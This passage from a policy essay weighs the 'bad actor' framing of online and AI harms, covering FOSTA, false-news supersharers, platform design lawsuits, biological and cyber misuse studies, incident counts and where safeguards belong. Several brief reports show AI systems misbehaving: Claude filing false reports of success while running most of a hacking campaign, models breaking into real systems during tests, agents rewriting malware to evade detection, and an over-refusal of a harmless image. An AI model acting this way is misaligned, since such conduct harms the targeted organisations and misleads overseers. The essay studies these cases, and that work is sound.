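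Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how prosecutors had used the new law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled platforms for commercial sex. Only one used FOSTA's new offence. Filter's *Federal Watchdog* identifies it as the June 2020 indictment of the operator of the site CityXGuide. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was still new and that charges such as racketeering and money laundering had worked well. Nobody had sought restitution for victims or won damages under the law's aggravated offence.

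FOSTA is an imperfect natural experiment because it came in the same week as the seizure of Backpage, and GAO could not separate their effects. After April 2018, many operators moved their sites overseas, and buyers and sellers scattered across other services, including ordinary social media. Prosecutors said this made evidence harder to gather. Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230, New GAO Report Points Out* (2021) recalls a speech in which Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, warned his colleagues that the bill would be ineffective and have harmful side effects.

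Services that had no wish to promote prostitution reacted quickly. Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements in March 2018, within days of the Senate's vote, saying it could not take the legal risk without endangering its other services. Many sex workers had used such sites to find and screen clients. In *Erased* (2020), a report by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about 72% of 98 people surveyed online said their income had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group recruited respondents through its own networks, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers generally. Advocacy groups told President Biden in 2021 that the law had also made trafficking victims harder to find, according to the Daily Dot.

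Supporters can answer that a criminal law may deter people without producing prosecutions, and that the operators who moved abroad evidently feared this one. A federal appeals court upheld FOSTA in 2023 after reading it narrowly. The New Republic argues that several groups behind the law also saw it as a step towards abolishing sex work altogether, so its effect on sex workers would not have troubled them.

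FOSTA does not refute the source premise, since traffickers act deliberately and Backpage knowingly profited from them. It is stronger evidence against the denial and cost premises. Prosecutors could already pursue the worst operators, and the added legal risk led cautious companies to close services that other people relied on.

### The few accounts that share most false news

The best evidence for concentrating on bad accounts comes from two studies of Twitter. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 accounts to American voter records and tracked links to websites that looked like news but lacked the editorial standards of news organisations during the 2016 election. Sixteen accounts, 0.1% of the panel, shared about 80% of those links, and 1% of the accounts received 80% of the exposure to them.

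Baribi-Bartov and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise for the 2020 election with 664,391 voters. This time 2,107 people, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to false-news sites. The researchers call them supersharers. Their average age was 58, about 60% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. About one in twenty voters in the panel followed at least one of them. Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that some of the heaviest sharers in 2016 used software to post, but the later team found that supersharers mostly seemed to retweet by hand.

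Removing these accounts would score very high on Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio. It would have stopped 80% of the false-news links in the panel while excluding 0.3% of its members, a ratio of more than 250. The ratio would be lower if one counted posts instead of members, because supersharers also post a great deal of other material. The company would also have silenced more than 2,000 real voters just before an election, most of them from one party, for sharing articles that were legal to share.

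Some evidence suggests that removing accounts reduces misinformation. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts that had promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation then circulated less, including among people who had followed the suspended accounts. But Trump also lost his account and left office in the same weeks, which gave people less to argue about and may explain part of the fall.

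Neither Twitter study shows that supersharers meant any harm. The researchers did not ask about their motives, and someone who retweets false stories all day may believe them all. The bad-actor framing is a claim about intent, so the finding that a few people do most of the sharing supports it only if those people are malicious. A daily limit on retweets would change the product for everyone and restrict supersharers the most, whatever their motives.

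### Habits and stories that nobody flagged

Ceylan and colleagues (2023) examined whether the design of social media platforms leads people to share false news. In four experiments, they showed 2,476 people true and false headlines formatted as Facebook posts and asked which they would share. The 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false headlines shared. Habitual users also shared headlines that contradicted their own politics, which partisans trying to mislead people would be unlikely to do. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that likes and comments teach people to share whatever attracts attention, until they do it without considering whether a story is true.

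In one of the experiments, some participants earned points for sharing accurate headlines, and they kept sharing more accurately after the points stopped. This is good evidence that a platform could train different habits, although people in an experiment know they are being watched, and what they share there has no effect on their friends.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that an internal Facebook presentation from 2016 had attributed 64% of the occasions when people joined extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools. The extremists who ran the groups were bad actors by most people's standards, but most of their new members had found them through Facebook's recommendations.

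Allen and colleagues (2024) studied which vaccine stories had persuaded the most people. They took 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they measured how a sample of the headlines changed people's willingness to be vaccinated. They used those results to predict the effect of the other links, then multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had seen the link.

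A story that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered a reader's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points, more than a typical unflagged sceptical story did. But flagged stories received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Nearly 55 million people saw a single *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a Covid vaccination. The story was accurate, but it could easily leave readers thinking that the vaccine had killed him. Allen and colleagues estimated that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while unflagged sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

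These are predictions about intentions, and some people who intend to refuse a vaccine get one anyway. Flagged stories may also have had few views partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people, in which case the low number partly reflects successful moderation. Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. Some of those who shared the *Tribune* story opposed vaccines and presumably chose it for that reason, so there was some malice, but no rule against fake accounts or false statements would have applied to them.

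The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Grinberg and Baribi-Bartov counted links to unreliable websites, which a few obsessive people share and which make up a small part of what most users read. Allen and colleagues estimated how much all popular vaccine stories persuaded people, and the stories that reached tens of millions of people mostly came from ordinary newspapers. Suspending every supersharer could therefore remove most links to false-news sites but barely change what the average user believes about vaccines. Removing accounts is more useful against outright falsehoods. Neither kind of study shows that most harm comes from people who intend it.

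### The European duty to assess design

The European Union's Digital Services Act, like the s-frame described earlier, focuses on the service rather than on individual culprits. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from how their services work and how people use them. These include the spread of illegal material and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and users' mental well-being. Platforms must also consider how deliberate manipulation, including the use of fake accounts, adds to each risk. They must then reduce the risks, for example by changing their recommendation software, and pay independent auditors to check the work. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

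In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission's view was that endless scrolling could put users on "autopilot". In July it made a similar finding against Facebook and Instagram. The Commission wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

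In November, the Commission made a third finding, that TikTok had not done enough to assess or reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which its personalised "For You" feed shows people more and more of the same harmful material. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, connects this to research by Amnesty International, where she works. Amnesty's researchers set up automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to these accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the proportion shown to accounts without that interest. This harm can happen without anyone intending to hurt a child, because someone who films a video about feeling hopeless may only want sympathy, and the software offers viewers more of what they have watched.

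All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can contest them before the Commission decides. A TikTok spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it by every available means. Dittmer worries that TikTok will make a few quick fixes and keep a design that many of its competitors share. She wants binding rules for the whole industry.

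### American lawsuits over addictive design

American plaintiffs have pursued a similar idea in court. They argue that features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds are product defects, so Section 230, which concerns other people's posts, should not protect the companies. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., and awarded her $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June that the judge had let the verdict stand. Both companies have appealed.

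The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case that also involved clear bad actors, the adults who sexually exploited children on its platforms. The state argued that Meta had concealed what it knew about this exploitation and about harm to children's mental health. The adults were responsible for their crimes, but the jury held Meta responsible for its own part. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, add warnings and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month.

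Meta tried to stop a larger federal case before trial by appealing on Section 230, but in August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to hear the appeal at that stage. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court's view was that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give companies immunity from being sued. Sophia Cope (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling would make small services pay for long lawsuits over users' speech, even when they would eventually win.

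The trial began on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement with 48 states and several territories. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years by the states' count, or about $18 billion by its own. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a daily limit of two hours, and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
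- no notifications during school hours or at night
- no visible counts of likes, and no cosmetic surgery filters
- the option of a feed that is not personalised
- stronger age checks, with an independent auditor to oversee compliance

Hidden likes and an unpersonalised feed change the product's design, but the time limits and age checks restrict access, and they keep out the people at risk rather than bad actors. A lawsuit about how Meta built its products has left adults with much the same feed as before. Age checks also have a drawback for everyone, because a platform that must identify teenagers has to learn something about the age of all its users.

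Meta (2026) presented the settlement as a continuation of its earlier work for teenagers and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. That is a fair description of structural harm, in which a company acting alone loses customers to rivals without protecting many children. About $5.3 billion of the payment depends on TikTok and YouTube introducing similar limits and paying matching sums. This also suits Meta, since, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, it would reduce any competitive disadvantage to the company. He also relays criticisms that the settlement amounts to regulatory capture and that the US constitution would not allow legislators to impose some of its terms.

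The companies have a stronger reply on causation, because it is difficult to show that a particular feature harmed a particular person. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) argues that plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about users' posts as product defects, leaving Section 230 with little effect. The argument has some merit, since an endless feed holds people only if they like what is in it. Techdirt also disputes the science of addiction behind the verdicts. Orben and Przybylski (2019) found in surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

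Even with an average that small, a minority could be seriously harmed, and a survey of general technology use provides little evidence about any one feature. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set binding limits on their phone use. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of participants' social media use. This supports the claim that the products keep people longer than they want to stay, but it does not show that the extra time makes teenagers ill.

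Since then the companies have avoided juries where they could. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million, and that TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap settled with two teenagers before a trial due to open in November. Settlements do not create precedents or require a company to admit anything. Thousands of similar cases are still pending, and so far only one verdict indicates what a jury might award an individual plaintiff.

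The Cambridge Analytica affair has also returned to court. Meta's August settlement resolved the participating states' claims that it had unlawfully shared users' information with the firm, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. New Mexico had not joined the settlement and took a separate privacy case to trial. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury found 26 wilful falsehoods, some about the investigation of outside apps that followed the scandal. The state asked the judge for a penalty of $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta argued that nobody had proved any harm and proposed $345 million to $3.45 billion.

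## Malicious use of AI and the evidence for it

Unlike Facebook, which blamed bad actors after a scandal, AI researchers made the bad-actor argument when most of the attacks they described were still hypothetical. Governments adopted it within about five years. Evidence now supports the uplift premise fairly well for hacking and fraud, but the premise remains uncertain for biological weapons. The source premise is harder to test because nobody keeps a reliable count of the harm AI causes.

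### How the argument reached governments

An early and influential version of the bad-actor framing appeared in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which followed a 2017 workshop at Oxford. Its 26 contributors came from universities, think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and companies including OpenAI. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more victims. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as imitating someone's voice, and attacks that were better targeted and harder to trace.

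Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which someone used an AI system, or broke into one, to undermine somebody else's security. They left accidents to other researchers and also set aside mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". Most earlier work on AI and society had dealt with unintended harms such as biased algorithms, so deliberate harm had been neglected. Allan Dafoe, one of the 26 co-authors, published his paper on structural risk with Zwetsloot a year later.

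"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made cautious proposals. It recommended that researchers think about misuse before publishing, and suggested exploring "central access licensing", in which customers use an AI system that stays on its developer's servers.

OpenAI soon tried something similar with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent text. In February 2019 it announced the model but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. It first released a version with less than a tenth as many parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had both worked on the 2018 report, were on OpenAI's policy staff by then.

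OpenAI used the delay to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and the version released in August scored 6.72. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But in November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

That finding more likely means that GPT-2 was of little use to criminals than that the precaution worked, because a copy of the full model had been available since August. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists at Brown University, had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it. The staged release therefore denied the technology to outsiders for only about six months. It probably had few downsides, and it made restricted access respectable among AI developers. In 2020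 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much stronger model, only through an interface, which let the company watch for abuse and charge for every use.

In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell asked when such restrictions are justified. Besides setting out the conditions described earlier, they divided misuse into steps. An attacker needs an AI model and other things, such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. The attack must then reach its victims, and afterwards the authorities can respond. Society can intervene at any of these steps, not only at the AI model.

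In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to report its safety test results and how they protected its weights. The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first two are forms of uplift and the third is misalignment. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

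The European Union based its AI Act on product safety and focused less on bad actors. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the act contains relatively little about people who misuse AI agents, but the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against misuse.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

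These changes come close to the kind of evidence that would show the effect of framing, since the institutes kept many of their staff and powers while the description of the danger changed. Their main work hardly changed, because both had already been testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking. The harms no longer listed were those that involve no bad actor. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the American institute's new agreement with outside researchers no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness. But a new American administration had brought in both the new language and the new priorities, so the language may have had no effect of its own. The British institute also continued to work on misaligned systems, and announced a £15 million fund for that research in July 2025.

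### Marginal risk

Testing the uplift premise means comparing an attacker who has AI with a similar attacker who does not. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls the difference marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. The paper covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the idea applies to any tool. For example, a chatbot that repeats what is in a library book adds little marginal risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

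Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that anyone who calls a model dangerous should describe the attack and the attacker, establish how great the risk already is and how well existing defences cope, and then show how much risk the model adds. The last steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state any assumptions. The researchers applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and concluded that the research was too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

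The results of these trials depend on what is being compared. Early trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, but by 2026 some developers were comparing one AI model with another. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-launch trial of whether Beam helped novices plan the recreation of a dangerous virus more than Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. The participants did not know which model they were using and did no laboratory work. The study was too small for a statistically significant result.

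This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one more model, since an attacker could use the rival's instead, but it is a poor guide for a government. If every developer measures its model against the last one released, each new model can look almost harmless while the total help available to attackers keeps growing.

### Trials with novices

Biological weapons are the strongest case for the bad-actor argument, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. The first controlled studies found little evidence that AI would help attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It lists a 2024 experiment in which 15 teams planned an attack, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. The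 quality of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly. That year OpenAI also tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, compared with 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people, but found no evidence that AI helped them.

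*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off, and blocked AI for the other half. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

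Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the confidence interval was wide, running from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

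The partial results slightly favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

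One interpretation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice and a chatbot cannot supply. A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, weakens this explanation. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed. But their notebooks showed that many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began with the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the practical part was as high as 41%.

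The AI had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, but acknowledge that people who went wrong early might have failed later anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest, which would make 41% too high for an average novice.

Novices gained far more on computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were an estimated 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants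 said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with AI, so they were still usually wrong. That matters because making a weapon requires getting a long series of steps right. But an attacker can try again, and in a large enough group a few people will do much better than average.

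METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect on a real attack. Hong and colleagues gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, but the novices had only eight weeks, little training in using AI, and models that are now well over a year old. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers.

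The danger would also grow more slowly than uplift. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Doubling a risk of that size would still justify considerable effort and expense. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This seems right because trials take months to run, and by the time they finish, newer models have replaced the ones tested.

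### Criminals and states that use AI

The evidence for fraud and hacking comes from actual crimes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after criminals used AI to impersonate the company's finance chief on a video call. Posing as the boss is an old form of fraud, and AI made it work over video.

AI developers see more malicious use of AI than anyone else. OpenAI said in October 2025 that attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new abilities from its models. A month later Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but the group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude's reports of success were sometimes false.

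Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases up to August 2026. A Russian-speaking group, whose methods matched those of a known Russian espionage unit, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malicious software and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

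Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its two most detailed cases are weak evidence for this because the attackers, Russian intelligence and ShinyHunters, were already highly skilled before they used Claude. The cases show skilled attackers becoming faster, which is also uplift, though not the kind that lets amateurs do expert work. The company's account of a politically motivated hacker is better evidence, because he or she used stolen access to Claude to attack several victims, which would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

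Anthropic knows what attackers did with Claude but not what they would have done without it, so its estimates of uplift have no control group. It also chose the cases and says they are not typical. An earlier Anthropic analysis covers more people, using 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to write malicious software or similar tools. This figure covers only people who were caught, who may be less careful than the rest.

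The category of misuse can also be stretched. Anthropic's September report lists seven kinds of misuse, including distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. A company that copies a competitor's product this way may break a contract, but it has little in common with someone trying to spread a disease.

Even the biological cases are ambiguous. News coverage attributed them to "bad actors", and *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which Claude refused to help write a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that all five cases involved scientists. A terrorist would be unlikely to apply for a grant. A state weapons programme might, but so might a researcher who believes the work will help to develop vaccines, and an accident in that researcher's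 laboratory could cause the same outbreak as a deliberate release. Gounder objects that American law has no adequate rules for such research, which left a company's voluntary refusal as the main safeguard. Such rules would apply to any scientist, whatever their motive and whether or not they used AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that criminals and state-linked attackers are actively using AI. It also concludes that nobody can yet say whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and that good data on how often people misuse AI are scarce.

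### Counting harms by intent

None of this shows that malicious people cause most of the harm from AI. Showing that would require counting the other harms too. Several databases collect reports of harm involving AI. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in early 2026. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had 9,218 because it uses AI to sort through news stories automatically.

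Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these two databases with a third. They removed duplicates and stories in which there was no harm or AI played no part, which left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. Two of their examples date from November 2024: Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search software cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Neither involved a malicious user. The first was a malfunction, and the second looks like structural harm.

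The share of AI harm that is deliberate depends on which incidents a researcher includes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) covers 499 reported incidents involving generative AI. It attributes most of them to the way people used the systems, and finds that the harm mostly fell on people other than the user. This gives the bad-actor framing some support for generative AI, since fake images and voices are easy to use against others. But "use" includes careless use, such as a lawyer submitting invented court cases. Older kinds of AI, such as driving software and automated benefits systems, mostly do harm without anyone intending it.

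The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository classified 35% of the risks it had collected as intentional and 37% as unintentional. It collected risks that researchers had written about, so these figures reflect what experts discuss more than what happens. No existing count reliably measures what share of actual harm is intentional.

Better coding of incidents would not solve the problem, because the databases depend on the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the two leading human-edited databases draw mainly on news and trade media. Journalists like stories with a culprit and a victim, as Iyengar's work on episodic news would predict. A fake video of a politician may be reported within hours, while a person rejected for a job by biased software may never learn of the bias. Some deliberate harm also goes unrecorded, because fraud victims are often ashamed and spies try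 not to be noticed. Nobody knows which kind of harm is missed more often. The databases also count a prank and a collapse in a country's independent news traffic as one incident each.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved in AI incidents had themselves reported fewer than 2% of them. They also compared 1,901 incidents with the risks the companies had disclosed to American investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of societal harms, such as those to public information, democracy and the distribution of power. A company has little financial reason to warn investors about harm spread across the public, because no single victim can easily sue.

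Ordinary crime gets too little attention as well. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of developers' documentation with recorded incidents, which found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers studied about 200 reported cases of misuse and found that most involved impersonating people or faking evidence with features anyone could use. So the bad-actor argument has directed much policy attention towards biological weapons and advanced hacking, while most recorded misuse is simple deception.

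Experts do not expect malicious people to be the main danger in future either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Two tied for the highest severity: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, whatever the reason they cause harm, and competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Weapons and cyberattacks came next, followed by the concentration of power and false information. Only the weapons category consists mainly of deliberate attacks by people using AI. The experts put the chance that competition causes a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6% if nobody takes new precautions. These are opinions and the numbers are uncertain, but the experts know the case for worrying about misuse. In the months after the study appeared in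 June 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests with no malicious user involved. The experts' category of dangerous capabilities covers this danger.

### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Even where malicious people are the problem, the AI model may be the wrong place to stop them. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. They compared a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things" (quoted in Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2024). A bank and a thief could both request the same polite email asking a customer to update payment details. The model cannot check where the link in the email leads, but email filters and web browsers can, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences there, at the later steps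 of Anderljung and Hazell's chain.

Training a model to refuse anything suspicious also makes it refuse some harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell report that in 2023 OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, agrees that many safeguards belong outside the model but argues that some work best inside it, and that the choice should be made case by case. A sexual image of a child is harmful in any context, so a developer loses nothing by making a model unable to produce one. The same is true of detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands, where a downstream filter might act too late.

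Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for relying on developers because only the company that builds a leading model can take the main responsibility for checking its training data, making it resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and watching for illegal requests. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed also assigned the most responsibility to developers and governments, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable.

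The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a developer can detect misuse that its model can't. A model has access to one conversation at a time, while the company that runs it can track an account's behaviour over months, which is how Anthropic could connect the Russian group's phishing, malware and stolen mailboxes. This advantage lasts only while the attacker depends on the company's service, and it shrinks when an open-weight model of similar ability appears some months later.

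A case from January 2026 shows why it matters who takes responsibility. People used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and some children into sexual images, which they posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The users were bad actors, but xAI had built a tool that did this on request, and it could change the tool far more easily than the police could find the users. It first limited the feature to paying customers, which left the tool itself unchanged, and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

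Ball's own proposal would make that kind of responsibility harder to enforce in court. Developers could volunteer for inspection by government-authorised private bodies and in return gain protection from certain lawsuits over what their customers did. A woman in one of the Grok pictures might then be able to sue the man who made it, if she could identify him, but not a certified company whose product he had used. Supporters could answer that no competent inspector would have certified a product that did this, but the scheme would then depend on how competent its inspectors were.

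## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The department came close to having to defend every premise of the bad-actor argument in one decision, which officials seldom have to do. It feared that foreign intelligence services would use the models, judged that barring foreigners would prevent this, accepted the loss to everyone else, and claimed the power to decide who could have access.

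### From limited release to shutdown

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but did not put it on general sale. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) explains that the company thought the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. About 50 organisations received a preview version under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

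The same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for new models.

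Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

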